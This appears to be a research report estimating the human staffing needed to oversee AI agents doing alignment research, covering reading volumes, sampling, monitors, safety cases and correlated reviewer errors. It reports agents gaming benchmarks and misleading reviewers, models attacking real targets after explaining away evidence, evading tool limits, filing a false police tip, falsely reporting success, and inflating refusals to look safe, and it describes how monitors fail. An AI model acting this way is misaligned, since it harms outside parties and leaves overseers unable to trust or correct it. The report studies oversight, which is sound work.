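| Problem and metric | Chose one problem and its score | Chose ten failures, three to five benchmarks for each, and a hidden benchmark |
| Scoring system | Built three sets of tasks and removed shortcuts | Inspected benchmarks by hand, set limits on side effects, isolated the hidden data |
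| Starting points | Gave nine agents different vague directions | Wrote a briefing for each failure; tested human ideas as starting points |
| During the run | Launched the agents; monitoring time unreported | Left approval of methods to AI monitors; human time unreported |
| Cheating | Disqualified entries and patched the environment | Wrote the rules; AI models screened the records |
| Transfer | Tried two methods on new tasks and one on a production model | Tested methods on hidden benchmarks, simulated conversations and larger models |
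| Authors | 5 | 3 |
| Human hours reported | About 112, if the seven days were eight-hour days | At most 240, for the 30 rival ideas |

Most of the reported hours were worked by the people the agents competed against, so they are the wrong hours to use for a staffing estimate. Neither study gives a figure for the work of setting up the agents and judging their output.

The time people spent inspecting benchmarks can be roughly estimated. Before admitting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues looked by hand at about 25 examples and 25 model responses. There were ten failures, each with three to five scored benchmarks and one hidden benchmark, which makes 40 to 60 benchmarks, or about 2,000 to 3,000 items. If each item took a minute, which is a guess, the inspection took 33 to 50 hours. Some benchmarks are parts of the same dataset, which may have saved time, but inspecting rejected candidates would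 have added some. The ten main runs used at most 2,400 agent-hours, so inspection may have taken one to two hours for every hundred hours of agent time, not counting the time people spent writing code or reading results.

The choice of benchmarks also mattered a great deal. When agents optimised a single benchmark for resistance to malicious instructions hidden in data, the best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12% on the other. An organisation with only the first benchmark would have thought the problem mostly solved.

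In the week-long runs, people also had to foresee that a model can look safer by refusing more requests, including harmless ones, and set a limit on refusals in advance. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring submission reached 48 points but exceeded the limit, while the best acceptable one reached 22. Without the limit, the agents would have delivered a model that scored very well on safety but was less helpful.

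The check on general abilities was less strict than it sounds. Scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten main methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, but every method passed because the check could only catch drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a retitled version of the paper, claims only that the methods "largely" preserve ability. Deciding how strongly to state a result is also human work.

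AI did most of the checking for cheating this time. One model read the records of 1,601 proposed methods and another reviewed the suspicious ones, confirming cheating in 39 (2.4%). In 26 of these, agents resubmitted the same model to try for a better score by chance. In ten they imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight they tried to mislead the reviewer; some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. One resubmission reached the top three in its run, but none of the 39 became a reported method. The monitor could catch only the kinds of cheating it recognised, and it relied on agents revealing their plans in their written reasoning. People had supplied its list of cheating categories, presumably with the April surprises in mind.

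Human research directions seem to have become less valuable between the two studies. In August, runs that began from a researcher's specific idea did no better than runs without one, which is consistent with April, when vague directions helped but specific ideas did not. Giving five agents five different human ideas in August didn't help either, and the agents converged again within about 20 methods. All the August agents had read the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published technique, and in a single comparison, an extra literature review raised the score from 21% to 29%. The agents were drawing on years of human research and on benchmarks that other groups had built, and the three-person author list doesn't include the people who did that work.

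### Evidence from other groups

Several groups published related work between August and October 2026. Only some of it concerns alignment, but it helps with two questions that the Anthropic studies leave open: how much supervision a run needs and how much work an agent-hour represents.

The best record of supervision comes from *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), a case study of an agent that designed neural networks over about ten weeks. During active phases, a person spent one to two hours a day watching for failures and getting the agent unstuck, in addition to the logged interventions. That adds up to 70–140 hours if every day was active. The agent was active for only about 10% of the ten weeks, or 168 hours, and the rest was training or waiting for a machine. So people may have spent up to 0.4–0.8 hours on oversight for each hour the agent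 was active, or 0.04–0.08 hours for each hour of the ten weeks.

*Athanor* (2026) shows the same problem with counting. Four agents ran experiments on training language models for 104 hours, or 416 agent-hours in total. They spent 15 of those agent-hours (3.6%) reading and analysing results and deciding what to do. The whole project cost about $11,800, of which running the agents was only 9%. Single training runs in the April study took up to two hours, so a large part of its 800 agent-hours was probably waiting too. If so, treating them as 800 hours of human research would overstate what the agents did, though an agent can also read and write much faster than a person.

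At the other extreme, *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five runs in which agents chose a question and wrote a paper in 6.5 to 11.7 active hours. A person supplied an access key, opened a terminal and did nothing else. Human labour during a run can therefore be close to zero, but someone would still have to read the papers to find out whether they are worth having.

Other researchers who looked at judgment still found people necessary. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports experiments on creating benchmarks, in which people remained pivotal, particularly for the initial ideas, and agents did poorly at finding cheating. People did both of these jobs in the Anthropic studies. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) describes a similar division of labour in work on protocols that let networked computers agree. People set the goals and safety requirements beforehand,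 steer long runs to avoid wasting them, and afterwards check whether an apparent improvement is real. Even with a computer-checked proof, a person has to confirm that the formal statement describes the actual protocol.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on interpretability, which is closer to alignment. It gave them 20 tasks with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. The agents came close to experts at telling a target concept from similar ones, but were well behind them at using what they found to steer the model's output. They often designed sensible experiments and then misread the measurements, so a lab that used such agents would need someone able to catch those mistakes.

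### What the studies imply for staffing

Anthropic calls the April problem "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has one objective measure of success. It was a crisp task, meaning that success can be verified and experts agree on it. Most alignment research involves fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and on which reasonable experts may disagree. The August failures were also crisp problems, at least once the authors accepted the benchmarks as good measures of them.

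The other advantage was that experiments took only half an hour to two hours, so agents could try hundreds of ideas and use the score to compare them. Chen and colleagues point out that harder failures may appear only when a model works for days, and that new or rare failures may have no benchmark. In those cases, people would have to discover the failure and work out how to measure it before the agents could start.

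In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) argues that designing benchmarks should count as conceptual research because it is often the hardest part of an empirical project, and AI could automate the rest without it. The two Anthropic studies fit that description well, so the savings they demonstrate apply to running experiments and proposing methods. They provide little evidence about the time needed to decide what to measure.

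Setting up a problem takes roughly the same human effort whether agents then work on it for 80 hours or 8,000, so at first a lab can add agents without adding staff. But the gains available on each problem run out. A second team starting from the April result could raise PGR on the chat task by at most 0.03. In the August run on the 72-billion-parameter model, the best method appeared 80 hours before the end of the week, and 112 later submissions failed to beat it. Adding agents then helps little until somebody supplies a new problem or a better measure.

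If each problem takes 800 agent-hours, as in April, and an agent-hour is worth an hour of human research, Leike's low-end target of 1,000 years of research a week would require about 2,600 new problems every week. Each person on a staff of 100 would have to handle 26 of them, spending about an hour and a half on each, including choosing the metric, checking for cheating and running the transfer tests. Fewer problems would be needed if each were larger. Shared tools would also save time, and three authors covered ten failures in August partly because they could reuse one system for all of them. Even so, inspecting a single benchmark at a minute per item would take 50 minutes, more than half the time available for a problem.

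## How many people it takes to check the output

Inspecting benchmarks takes about the same time however long the agents then run, but every extra agent and every extra hour produces more text to read. Simon Lermen, a researcher at the training programme MATS, has made the most explicit estimate of how much more text the agents would produce than people could read.

### Lermen's estimate

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, imagines a lab with 10,000 AI researchers running around the clock and 1,000 people who do nothing but read. The estimate has three steps:

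1. Each agent writes about 1,000 tokens a second. (A token is the unit of text a language model produces, usually a short word or part of a longer one.) Together the agents write 10 million tokens a second, or 864 billion a day, which Lermen rounds to a trillion.
2. A person who reads 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week gets through 600,000 words. A thousand such people read 600 million words a week, or about 86 million a day averaged over seven days, which Lermen rounds to 100 million.
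3. If one token counts as one word, the agents write about 10,000 times as much as the people can read.

Reading everything would therefore take about ten million people, or a thousand for each agent. Lermen's point is that something other than people would have to do nearly all the reading.

The gap also grows. Lermen cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. If the number of agents grows at the same rate, after four years they will write about a million times as much as the thousand people can read. That figure excludes any gains from more efficient models.

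### Testing the assumptions

The figure of 10,000 agents is a projection. Lermen writes that Anthropic has already reported running thousands of automated alignment researchers in parallel, but the main run of the April study used nine. Lermen says the argument doesn't depend on the exact number. That is fair, since even nine agents at this speed would need 9,000 readers.

The speed matters more. Lermen takes it from an Nvidia report on how fast its Blackwell chips could run Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, for a single user. An agent doing research doesn't write continuously at that rate, because it has to wait for experiments. The agent in the ten-week architecture study, for example, was active only about 10% of the time. An agent that writes 1,000 tokens a second for 5% of the time averages 50 a second. Lermen answers that other agents will use the chips in the meantime.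 That is probably right for a fixed stock of chips, but the lab would then have many more than 10,000 agents.

Lermen also counts all the text, including the agents' private reasoning, whereas nobody supervises human researchers by reading everything they think. If each agent instead averages 50 tokens a second, the agents write about 300 billion tokens a week. If only 1% of that text needs a human reader, and a token is about three-quarters of an English word, people would have to read 2.3 billion words a week, which would take about 3,800 of them working full time. This calculation is the report's own, and the 50 tokens and the 1% are assumptions not based on measurements. At Lermen's rate of one word per token, the answer would be about 5,000 people.

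The table shows how many full-time readers 10,000 agents would need under different assumptions, at three-quarters of a word per token.

| Share of text that people read | 1,000 tokens a second | 50 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 7.6 million | 378,000 |
| 1% | 76,000 | 3,800 |
| 0.1% | 7,600 | 380 |
| 0.01% | 760 | 38 |

The share of output that people must read is the hardest of these numbers to know, and it affects the answer as much as any other. The assumed reading speed is also generous, since 250 words a minute is comfortable for a novel but hardly anyone could keep it up on experiment logs for eight hours a day. If each reader managed 100 words a minute for 25 hours a week, they would get through a quarter as much, and the work would need about 15,000 readers instead of 3,800.

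Even 3,800 readers is high compared with what the plans assume. If an hour of an agent's time is worth an hour of a person's, 10,000 agents do about 800 years of research a week, a little less than the low end of Leike's target. The readers would spend 0.09 hours on each hour of that research, so by the formula given earlier, output could never exceed 11 hours of research per hour of a person's time. Leike expected to have at most a hundred people, who could read about one word in 38.

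The problem also arises with fewer than 10,000 agents. At 50 tokens a second, an agent writes in an hour what a person takes nine hours to read, so reading 1% of that hour's output takes about five minutes. If Anthropic's six agent-hours per employee-hour produced text at that rate, reading 1% of the text would take more than half of every employee's working day.

### Reading a random sample

The simplest way to read less is to pick outputs at random. If people read a fraction p of the outputs, and an error occurs in k of them, the chance that at least one faulty output lands in the sample is

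P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Share sampled | Error occurs once | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Sampling works well for common errors. If one output in a hundred has a certain fault, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including an example, whether the agents have produced ten thousand outputs or ten million. A lab can therefore estimate how often its agents misreport a result with a small staff.

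Checking a random sample works badly for rare errors, and one rare error may be enough to do great harm. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found six in which Claude models had affected real organisations on the internet, according to its report as quoted by Willison (2026). A 1% random sample would have contained 1,410 runs and had only a 6% chance of including any of the six. For a 95% chance, people would have had to read 39% of the runs, or about 55,000.

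In its September assessment of these incidents, Anthropic puts the bad runs at roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. If the model wrote 50 tokens a second, a person would need more than two weeks to read a ten-hour run.

The formula also assumes that a reader who sees the error will recognise it. The same incidents show that readers can fail to do so even when they know which transcripts to look at. In each test, the developers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. In July Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed those targets were simulated, as the models had written in their reasoning. It largely withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers had rerun the models from different points in the transcripts, changed the evidence they were shown and examined their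 internal activity. The researchers concluded that the most worrying model, Claude Mythos 5, had explained away considerable evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's stated beliefs.

The first people to read the six runs were those best placed to do it, yet they got the question that mattered most for alignment wrong. Correcting the mistake took about six weeks and a set of experiments. Estimates based on reading speed count only reading time, so they may greatly understate the work.

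### Summaries

A lab could instead have AI systems condense the output to a length people can read. On Lermen's figures, this would take about 10,000-fold compression, which would reduce a 300-page book to roughly ten words. On the lower figures, the 3,800 readers would need the output compressed a hundredfold, which would reduce a book to the length of a short review or less.

People who read a summary can judge only what is in it, so they have to trust the summariser to know which details matter. They can't tell from the summary whether the summariser left out a flaw. Trusting the summariser is also somewhat circular because, as Lermen points out, a reliable, aligned overseer is one of the things alignment research is supposed to produce. A lab can't simply assume it has one while it does the research.

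*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) suggests that agents periodically write a few new papers meant to convey the lessons of a much larger body of research. To measure whether the new papers keep what matters, a second agent reads only them and tries to predict the conclusions of the originals, with better predictions giving a higher score. People would have far less to read, but this would not help with a mistake that runs through the original research, because an accurate summary would repeat it.

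### Monitors that pass doubtful cases to people

The third approach is to have AI monitors read everything and send people only the suspicious cases. Labs already do this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, for example, describes a classifier that looks for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test environment. When it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

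The search that followed the July incidents shows how much labour monitors can save. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Reviewing those at one minute each would have taken a person about 74 years of full-time work. The search found the known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

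However, this was the second attempt. The July review had also relied on an AI search, which left out a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic's staff found that set in August only because they were gathering material for METR. It contained a fourth incident, dating from January.

Monitors can also examine the right evidence and misjudge it. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the three main incidents. The live monitors did well, but a new set that reviews transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the worst of the three, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. People had made the same mistake in July. Monitors that depend on written reasoning also have a longer-term problem, because models don't always write down what influences them. Lermen adds that an automated researcher looking for efficiency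 might adopt methods that let models reason without words, which would remove the text that the monitors read.

The number of people needed depends mostly on false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flagged one transcript in a thousand, 481 million transcripts would produce 481,000 false alarms. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take one person about 19 years, working full time. The four incidents involved seven runs, so a reviewer would see about 69,000 false alarms for every real one. People don't stay alert under those conditions. Lermen cites research on other kinds of automation in which operators stopped double-checking once the first few outputs had turned out fine, and expects the effect to be stronger here because the work is hard to spot-check. A lab could therefore hire enough people to review every alarm and still get very little real checking.

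### A false tip to the police

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes another set of cases, which shows what checks can miss when an action breaks no explicit rule. Models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data, used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact.

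Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On July 18 it reached a page about an unsolved murder and used a Philadelphia police form to say that it might have information. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7. They then found it in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators.

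The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). News reports put the delay at two months, though 81 days passed between the tip and the notification. Anthropic presumably spent some of that time investigating after it had found the tip, so the 81 days don't show how long the tip went unnoticed.

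A single form among many harmless web tasks is close to the worst case for random sampling, since a 1% sample has a 1% chance of including it. A monitor that looked for broken rules might not have flagged it either, because the instructions barred the model from creating accounts, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out forms.

Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until its monitoring could "reliably catch behaviors like these". Restricting what agents can do is another way to reduce the number of reviewers needed. It may be the best way for checking actions, because an agent can't do anything on a website it can't reach. It helps less with research findings, because a wrong conclusion does harm when people believe it, and restricting the agent doesn't prevent that.

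### The "Automation collapse" argument

All of these methods assume that people, or monitors, can tell a good result from a bad one. A lab might hope to avoid this assumption by testing. It would let AI systems invent alignment methods, train models with those methods, run safety tests on the models and keep whatever passes. People would then read test results instead of millions of pages of reasoning.

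Irving, Korbak and Hilton (2024), in *Automation collapse*, argue that this saves less human work than it seems to. Their starting point is an alignment method that people design and AI systems only fill in, for example by labelling the parts of a network. Before relying on such a method, a lab should have a safety case, which is a structured argument that the method will avoid the known dangers. Now suppose that an AI system designs the method and people check it only by testing. To be equally confident, they need a reason to believe that an unsafe model would fail the tests. They can get one in two ways:

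- They can work out what the AI system did and why the result should be safe. But then they are reading and judging its reasoning, which is what they had hoped to avoid.
- They can argue that the whole arrangement of AI researcher, research environment and tests would catch an unsafe model. But people designed that arrangement, so it is itself a human-written safety method and needs the same kind of safety case.

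The second route is the "collapse" in the title. The safety case has to deal with the familiar problems of supervising AI systems. A model may detect that an argument is flawed without being able to show people where the flaw is. People may make systematic mistakes that a model can exploit. A long process may be unsafe even though each step looks safe. A lab might reply that its tests remain trustworthy because its agents search only lightly for ways to score well, but it would still have to explain how much searching is safe, and why.

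Irving, Korbak and Hilton accept that automation might make progress much faster, but they advise labs to ask whether a less automated version would work as well. A weaker model in a simpler environment is cheaper, easier to secure and easier to analyse. For example, people could train one model specifically to rewrite situations until another misbehaves, instead of letting an agent design any experiment to expose a bad model.

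The number of people needed for assurance depends on how many methods need a safety case, not on how much text there is to check. A lab that needed one new safety case for each generation of models might manage with a small group, however many agents it ran. If every new method needed its own safety case, the work would grow with the research. Automation doesn't reduce the work in either case. If assurance took 5% of the hours in human-run alignment research (an invented figure) and people had to keep doing all of it, output per person could rise at most twentyfold.

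One reader of the post restated the argument more generally. People can learn whether a process is safe by reasoning about its design or by running it and examining its outputs, but if they rely on the outputs, they still need an argument that these would look different if the process were unsafe. The same reader noted that nothing rules out this argument being easy to make. This seems to be the main way an optimist could dispute the conclusion, since it depends on how hard the safety case is, not merely on the need for one.

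Another reader objected that if tests need a prior argument that they would reveal danger, then reading an AI system's reasoning needs a prior argument that people can tell good reasoning from bad. The objection seems right, and it makes the position worse for automation, because every way of checking then needs a prior argument.

A third exchange concerned the advice to automate less. The answer was that this advice mainly means limiting what the AI researcher may do, which may not always be possible. The answer included the concession that nobody yet has well-developed arguments that people can recognise correct automated safety work, so the advice is hard to test.

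The argument is also hard to turn into a number of people. Under it, automated methods need about as much assurance as human-written ones should have, so the number depends on how much that is. A lab that currently writes thin safety cases could match its own standard with very few people, but that standard may be lower than it should be.

### Errors that extra reviewers would also miss

The estimates so far treat reviewers as interchangeable, so that doubling their number catches more errors. Bowkis and colleagues, who work with Irving at the UK government's AI Security Institute, give reasons to doubt this. Their argument applies even if the agents make only unintentional mistakes. It concerns tasks where human judgment is unreliable, such as deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much larger one.

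The first reason is that developers train models on human approval, which removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they don't. Suppose agents make 100 errors, 90 easy to spot and 10 hard, and reviewers catch 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. They find 82 errors and miss 18. If training then removes nine-tenths of the easy errors, 19 errors remain and reviewers find about nine of them. The research has improved, because reviewers miss only about ten errors instead of 18. But they now catch under half of the errors, and adding a reviewer helps much less than before. Bowkis and colleagues think that continued training could also make the remaining errors increasingly hard to see.

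Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that builds a test for scheming (secretly pursuing a hidden goal) and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming. Anyone can fix this once someone points it out. Current models also make many cruder errors, most of which reviewers can still catch fairly easily. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

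The other main problem is correlation between reviewers, who may all miss the same errors. If five reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of noticing an error, at least one of them will notice it 97% of the time. But if they all miss the same half of the errors because they share the same training and assumptions, five reviewers, or even fifty, will catch no more than one does. Sampling has the same problem, because an error that every agent makes will turn up in the sample but go uncaught if no reader recognises it.

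Correlation can also mislead people even when each paper is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next model isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose a lab starts at even odds that the model is scheming, and each paper halves those odds. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is still a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong and the papers show nothing, the probability is about 10%. Ten reviewers who each checked one paper could all do their jobs perfectly, and the lab would still be badly overconfident.

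Somebody has to read the papers together and look for what they have in common. A lab can't speed this up much by adding people, because dividing the work hides the problem. Scalable oversight has the same difficulty. Its methods usually break a hard judgment into easier ones and combine the answers, but according to Bowkis and colleagues, existing methods have no good way to combine answers whose errors are related. Some of the smaller judgments will also still be hard enough that experts disagree. Breaking up the task still helps if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody yet knows how often they are in alignment research.

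Errors could also spread between agents. The agents in Anthropic's April study shared their results, so some could have built on a flawed result before anyone rejected it. Someone would then have to find out which agents used it and check their work, and none of the estimates above include that time.

Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that would help settle how many reviewers a lab needs. In one, non-experts would use agents to redo finished research that the models haven't seen, with different team structures and ways of reviewing. In another, one group would have agents hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second group would try to find them with AI help. Either experiment would measure what fraction of errors a given number of people catches, a figure that no published plan for automating alignment research reports.

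### Leike's premise

Leike instead expects evaluating alignment research to be easier than doing it. This is true of many kinds of work. A mathematical proof can take years to find and an afternoon to check, and running tests is a quick way to check a program that took a week to write.

Leike also told Filan that a lab could keep the checking easy by giving AI systems small, self-contained tasks and having people judge each step, as OpenAI had done when it trained a model on feedback about every line of a mathematical solution, not just the final answer. This might make the AI a less capable researcher, but Leike thought that acceptable because an internal research tool doesn't have to compete in a market.

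The best direct evidence that checking takes less work than solving comes from Wen and colleagues, who said they spent far less time verifying their agents' solutions than they would have spent finding them. However, their problem had a single numerical score. Bowkis and colleagues use the history of physics to illustrate problems without such a score. Most physicists in the 19th century accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, although the evidence was lacking, and it took the Michelson–Morley experiment and then special relativity to change their minds. Science could recover because being wrong for decades wasn't catastrophic, but a lab that wrongly judges a powerful model to be safe may not get a second attempt.

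So the premise is probably right for crisp tasks and doubtful for fuzzy ones. Even where it is right, checking may not be easy enough. If checking takes a tenth of the time the research would have taken, one person can still produce at most ten times as much as they could unaided, and Leike's low-end target requires 520 times as much.

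## Which jobs stay with people as automation advances

People keep several jobs in a partly automated research programme, including choosing the questions, checking the work, and deciding whether the answers are good enough to act on. AI systems will probably take over these jobs at different times, so the number of people a plan needs depends on the stage of automation it describes.

### Two stages of automation

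Bowkis and colleagues describe automated alignment research as a cycle in which people delegate more each time. The current AI agents and human researchers study how to align the next, more capable agent. They then combine the evidence into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is safe to use. If the probability is high enough, the lab puts that agent to work, including on the research for the following assessment.

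In the early stage, agents do fairly open-ended tasks, such as improving a model's score on an alignment metric, building test environments and watching other models for misbehaviour. People set the targets and research directions and assemble the overall safety assessment. For that assessment, they must judge whether an experiment's results would hold outside it, whether a model has really improved or only learned to score well, and whether the experiments cover enough situations.

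The agents already make some judgments at this stage. An agent that attacks a model to find its faults has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to interpret a transcript and how to present the results. People later rely on these decisions when they make larger ones.

In the later stage, agents invent new metrics and lines of research and write a growing share of the safety assessments, which gradually come to use concepts unfamiliar to people. People evaluate this work, steer it at a high level and allocate resources. Bowkis and colleagues compare this role to that of a funding body judging the results of a grant.

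The comparison with a funder suggests a small staff, since a funder can pay for far more research than its employees could do. But funders usually depend on outside experts for their reviews, and most of those experts are active researchers. If agents do nearly all the research, fewer people will have that experience. Reviewing also gets harder, because a hidden flaw in a metric an agent designed will affect every later study that uses it. Bowkis and colleagues don't give dates or headcounts for either stage.

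### Africa's forecasts

*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, March 2026) gives dates and divides alignment work into four categories. Work is easier to automate if people can verify the output with little effort, specify the task well and get quick feedback. It also helps if plenty of training data exists and the task doesn't combine many fields.

| Category | Example | Forecast |
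|---|---|---|
| Specified execution | Training an interpretability tool on one layer of a model, with given settings | Nearly all automated between September 2026 and March 2027; mathematical work perhaps 6–12 months later |
| Open-ended technical work | Designing a new test for sycophancy | Empirical projects of about a week by mid-2027, but not a full research cycle |
| Formalization | Defining "deceptive alignment" (behaving well in training to hide other goals) precisely enough to test for it | About a twofold gain from AI help; no step change before September 2027 |
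| Strategic judgment | Deciding whether a research direction is worth pursuing | Last of the four; no substantial automation before September 2027 |

Africa considers formalization the main constraint. Three of the five research agendas Africa's team was pursuing explicitly lacked the right precise questions. An AI system can suggest 20 ways to make a vague worry precise, but a person still has to recognize which one captures the worry.

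The forecast for open-ended work extrapolates from METR's measure of the length of tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long the tasks would take a person. Africa starts from 14.5 hours and assumes a doubling every 129 days, which gives 100–120 hours by spring 2027. That is 13 to 15 eight-hour working days, which implies projects of nearly three weeks. Africa's figure of four to five days is correct only for 24-hour days.

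Africa and Leike both gave Bowkis and colleagues feedback on their paper, so the three sources are not fully independent.

### How the forecasts have held up

AI had taken over much of the work of carrying out specified tasks before Africa wrote. According to *Alignment is not solved*, by January 2026 Claude was already doing most of the coding, standard procedures and transcript reading for Anthropic's alignment research.

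Claude also audited models for misalignment. This work is partly open-ended, but people still supply the scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that the audited model can prevent only by harming someone. An auditing agent then tries to get the audited model to misbehave, and another model judges the result.

Claude had also passed the alignment team's brainstorming interview, which comes closest to testing strategic judgment. Version 3.7, released in early 2025, was the first to pass, but almost a year later Leike still described taste as something the team might struggle to automate. Suggesting good ideas in an interview is probably easier than deciding which of them a team should spend its next six months on.

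By late 2026, AI was doing more of the execution. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' own figures. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged in November. On a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, AI did at least "large chunks" of over 90% of the company's AI research and development. Claude "leads" 26% of that research and development, up from under 1% in February, although people still supervise the work and approve its outputs. Anthropic reported no measured category of work in which Claude was fully autonomous. Africa's forecast for specified execution therefore looks about right, with a few months left in the forecast period.

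Africa's forecast for mathematics now looks much too cautious. In March, the best model solved 37.5% of the hardest problems on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and Africa expected automation of even well-specified theory to lag behind that of machine-learning experiments. In September, OpenAI's agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow. Solving it required new ideas as well as careful execution, so it also counts as open-ended technical work.

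According to Pistillo and colleagues, about 10,000 agents worked on the proof for 88 hours and wrote 130 billion tokens. That is about 41 tokens a second for each agent, close to the 50 used in the reading estimates above. One person reading full-time would need about 3,500 to 4,500 years to read all of it, but nobody had to because a computer verified the proof.

The result is much weaker evidence about formalization. Mathematicians had agreed on a precise statement of the Navier–Stokes problem decades earlier, but there is no agreed statement of what it means for one model to align the next. Africa reports a similar argument that theory might lag because people find it hard to verify whether an abstraction has kept what matters. Somebody still has to decide whether the assumptions of an alignment theorem describe real models. If proofs become easy to produce, theorists will probably spend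 much more of their time on that.

The best recent evidence on formalization is Meta's *Aligning Autoresearch*, in which an agent built benchmarks of ten tasks each and revised them over ten rounds to make them harder while keeping them fair. Claude Opus 5, which took no part in building the benchmarks, then attempted them. It scored 98% on the one the agent designed unaided, which was therefore too easy to be useful. On a benchmark about whether authors' replies to peer reviewers resolve the criticism, Claude scored 83% when a person had given the agent a one-sentence goal, and 66% when a person had written a detailed specification and chosen the sources. The same change lowered the score only from 91% to 84% on a benchmark about avoiding dead-end research ideas.

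The comparison is rough because it includes only one unaided run, in which the agent also chose its own topic, and it doesn't separate the effect of the specification from that of the sources. Still, detailed human direction clearly helped in at least one case.

Leike proposes making tasks without clear criteria measurable. His examples include automated audits for production models and automated attacks for control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. Once a measure exists, agents can do much of the remaining work. But frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, points out that people still have to decide which measures are worth improving, and that some questions are hard to make measurable, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

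There is little evidence on strategic judgment. One person told Africa that by the end of 2026 people might no longer have better judgment than AI, which Africa considered highly speculative. Pistillo and colleagues report that people still set the higher-level directions at the leading companies, but this doesn't show whether their judgment is better than AI's.

### The remaining human jobs

The number of people a lab needs depends heavily on which jobs require more staff as the volume of AI work grows. Suppose the jobs that don't grow need 50 people in total, and the others need one person for every 1,000 agents. A lab with 10,000 agents then needs 60 people, but a lab with a million needs 1,050. These numbers are invented, and no published plan distinguishes between the two kinds of job. The last column of the table is an inference from what each job involves.

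| Job | When sources expect AI to take it over | How its staffing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Setting direction | Africa: among the last, after September 2027. Bowkis and colleagues: agents propose directions in the later stage, but people keep high-level steering | Mostly fixed; grows with the number of separate research programmes |
| Formalizing questions | Africa: no step change before September 2027 | Grows with the number of new questions, not with the work agents do on each |
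| Designing evaluations | Bowkis and colleagues: the later stage, undated. Cotton-Barratt: harder to automate than the rest of empirical research | Grows with the number of failures to test for and with each generation of models |
| Running the agents and their infrastructure | Africa's forecast for specified work implies mostly by March 2027 | Grows with the number of agents, unless better tools or AI reviewers absorb the growth |
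| Combining evidence | Bowkis and colleagues: gradually in the later stage, undated. Africa: among the last | Roughly fixed for each generation of models |
| Deciding on deployment | Pistillo and colleagues: still human, but delegation may begin soon and could be complete in 2027–2028 | Fixed; a few senior people and their advisers at each lab |
| Independent auditing | No forecast | Grows with the number of labs and models |

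The job of running the agents grows most directly with the volume of AI work. Wilmers and colleagues found that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Pistillo and colleagues cite the same research as finding that about 80% of the time in Claude sessions is spent waiting for human input. If so, removing people altogether could make the sessions up to five times as fast. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, describes the 80% as a share of the delays, not of the whole session, which would mean a smaller gain.

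A lab can also keep this job small by having people read a smaller share of the output. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them after AI systems have filtered and summarised the flags. If each review takes half an hour, which is a guess, that is 25 hours of work a week, less than one full-time job. Spending five minutes on every flagged transcript would take about 210 people working full-time.

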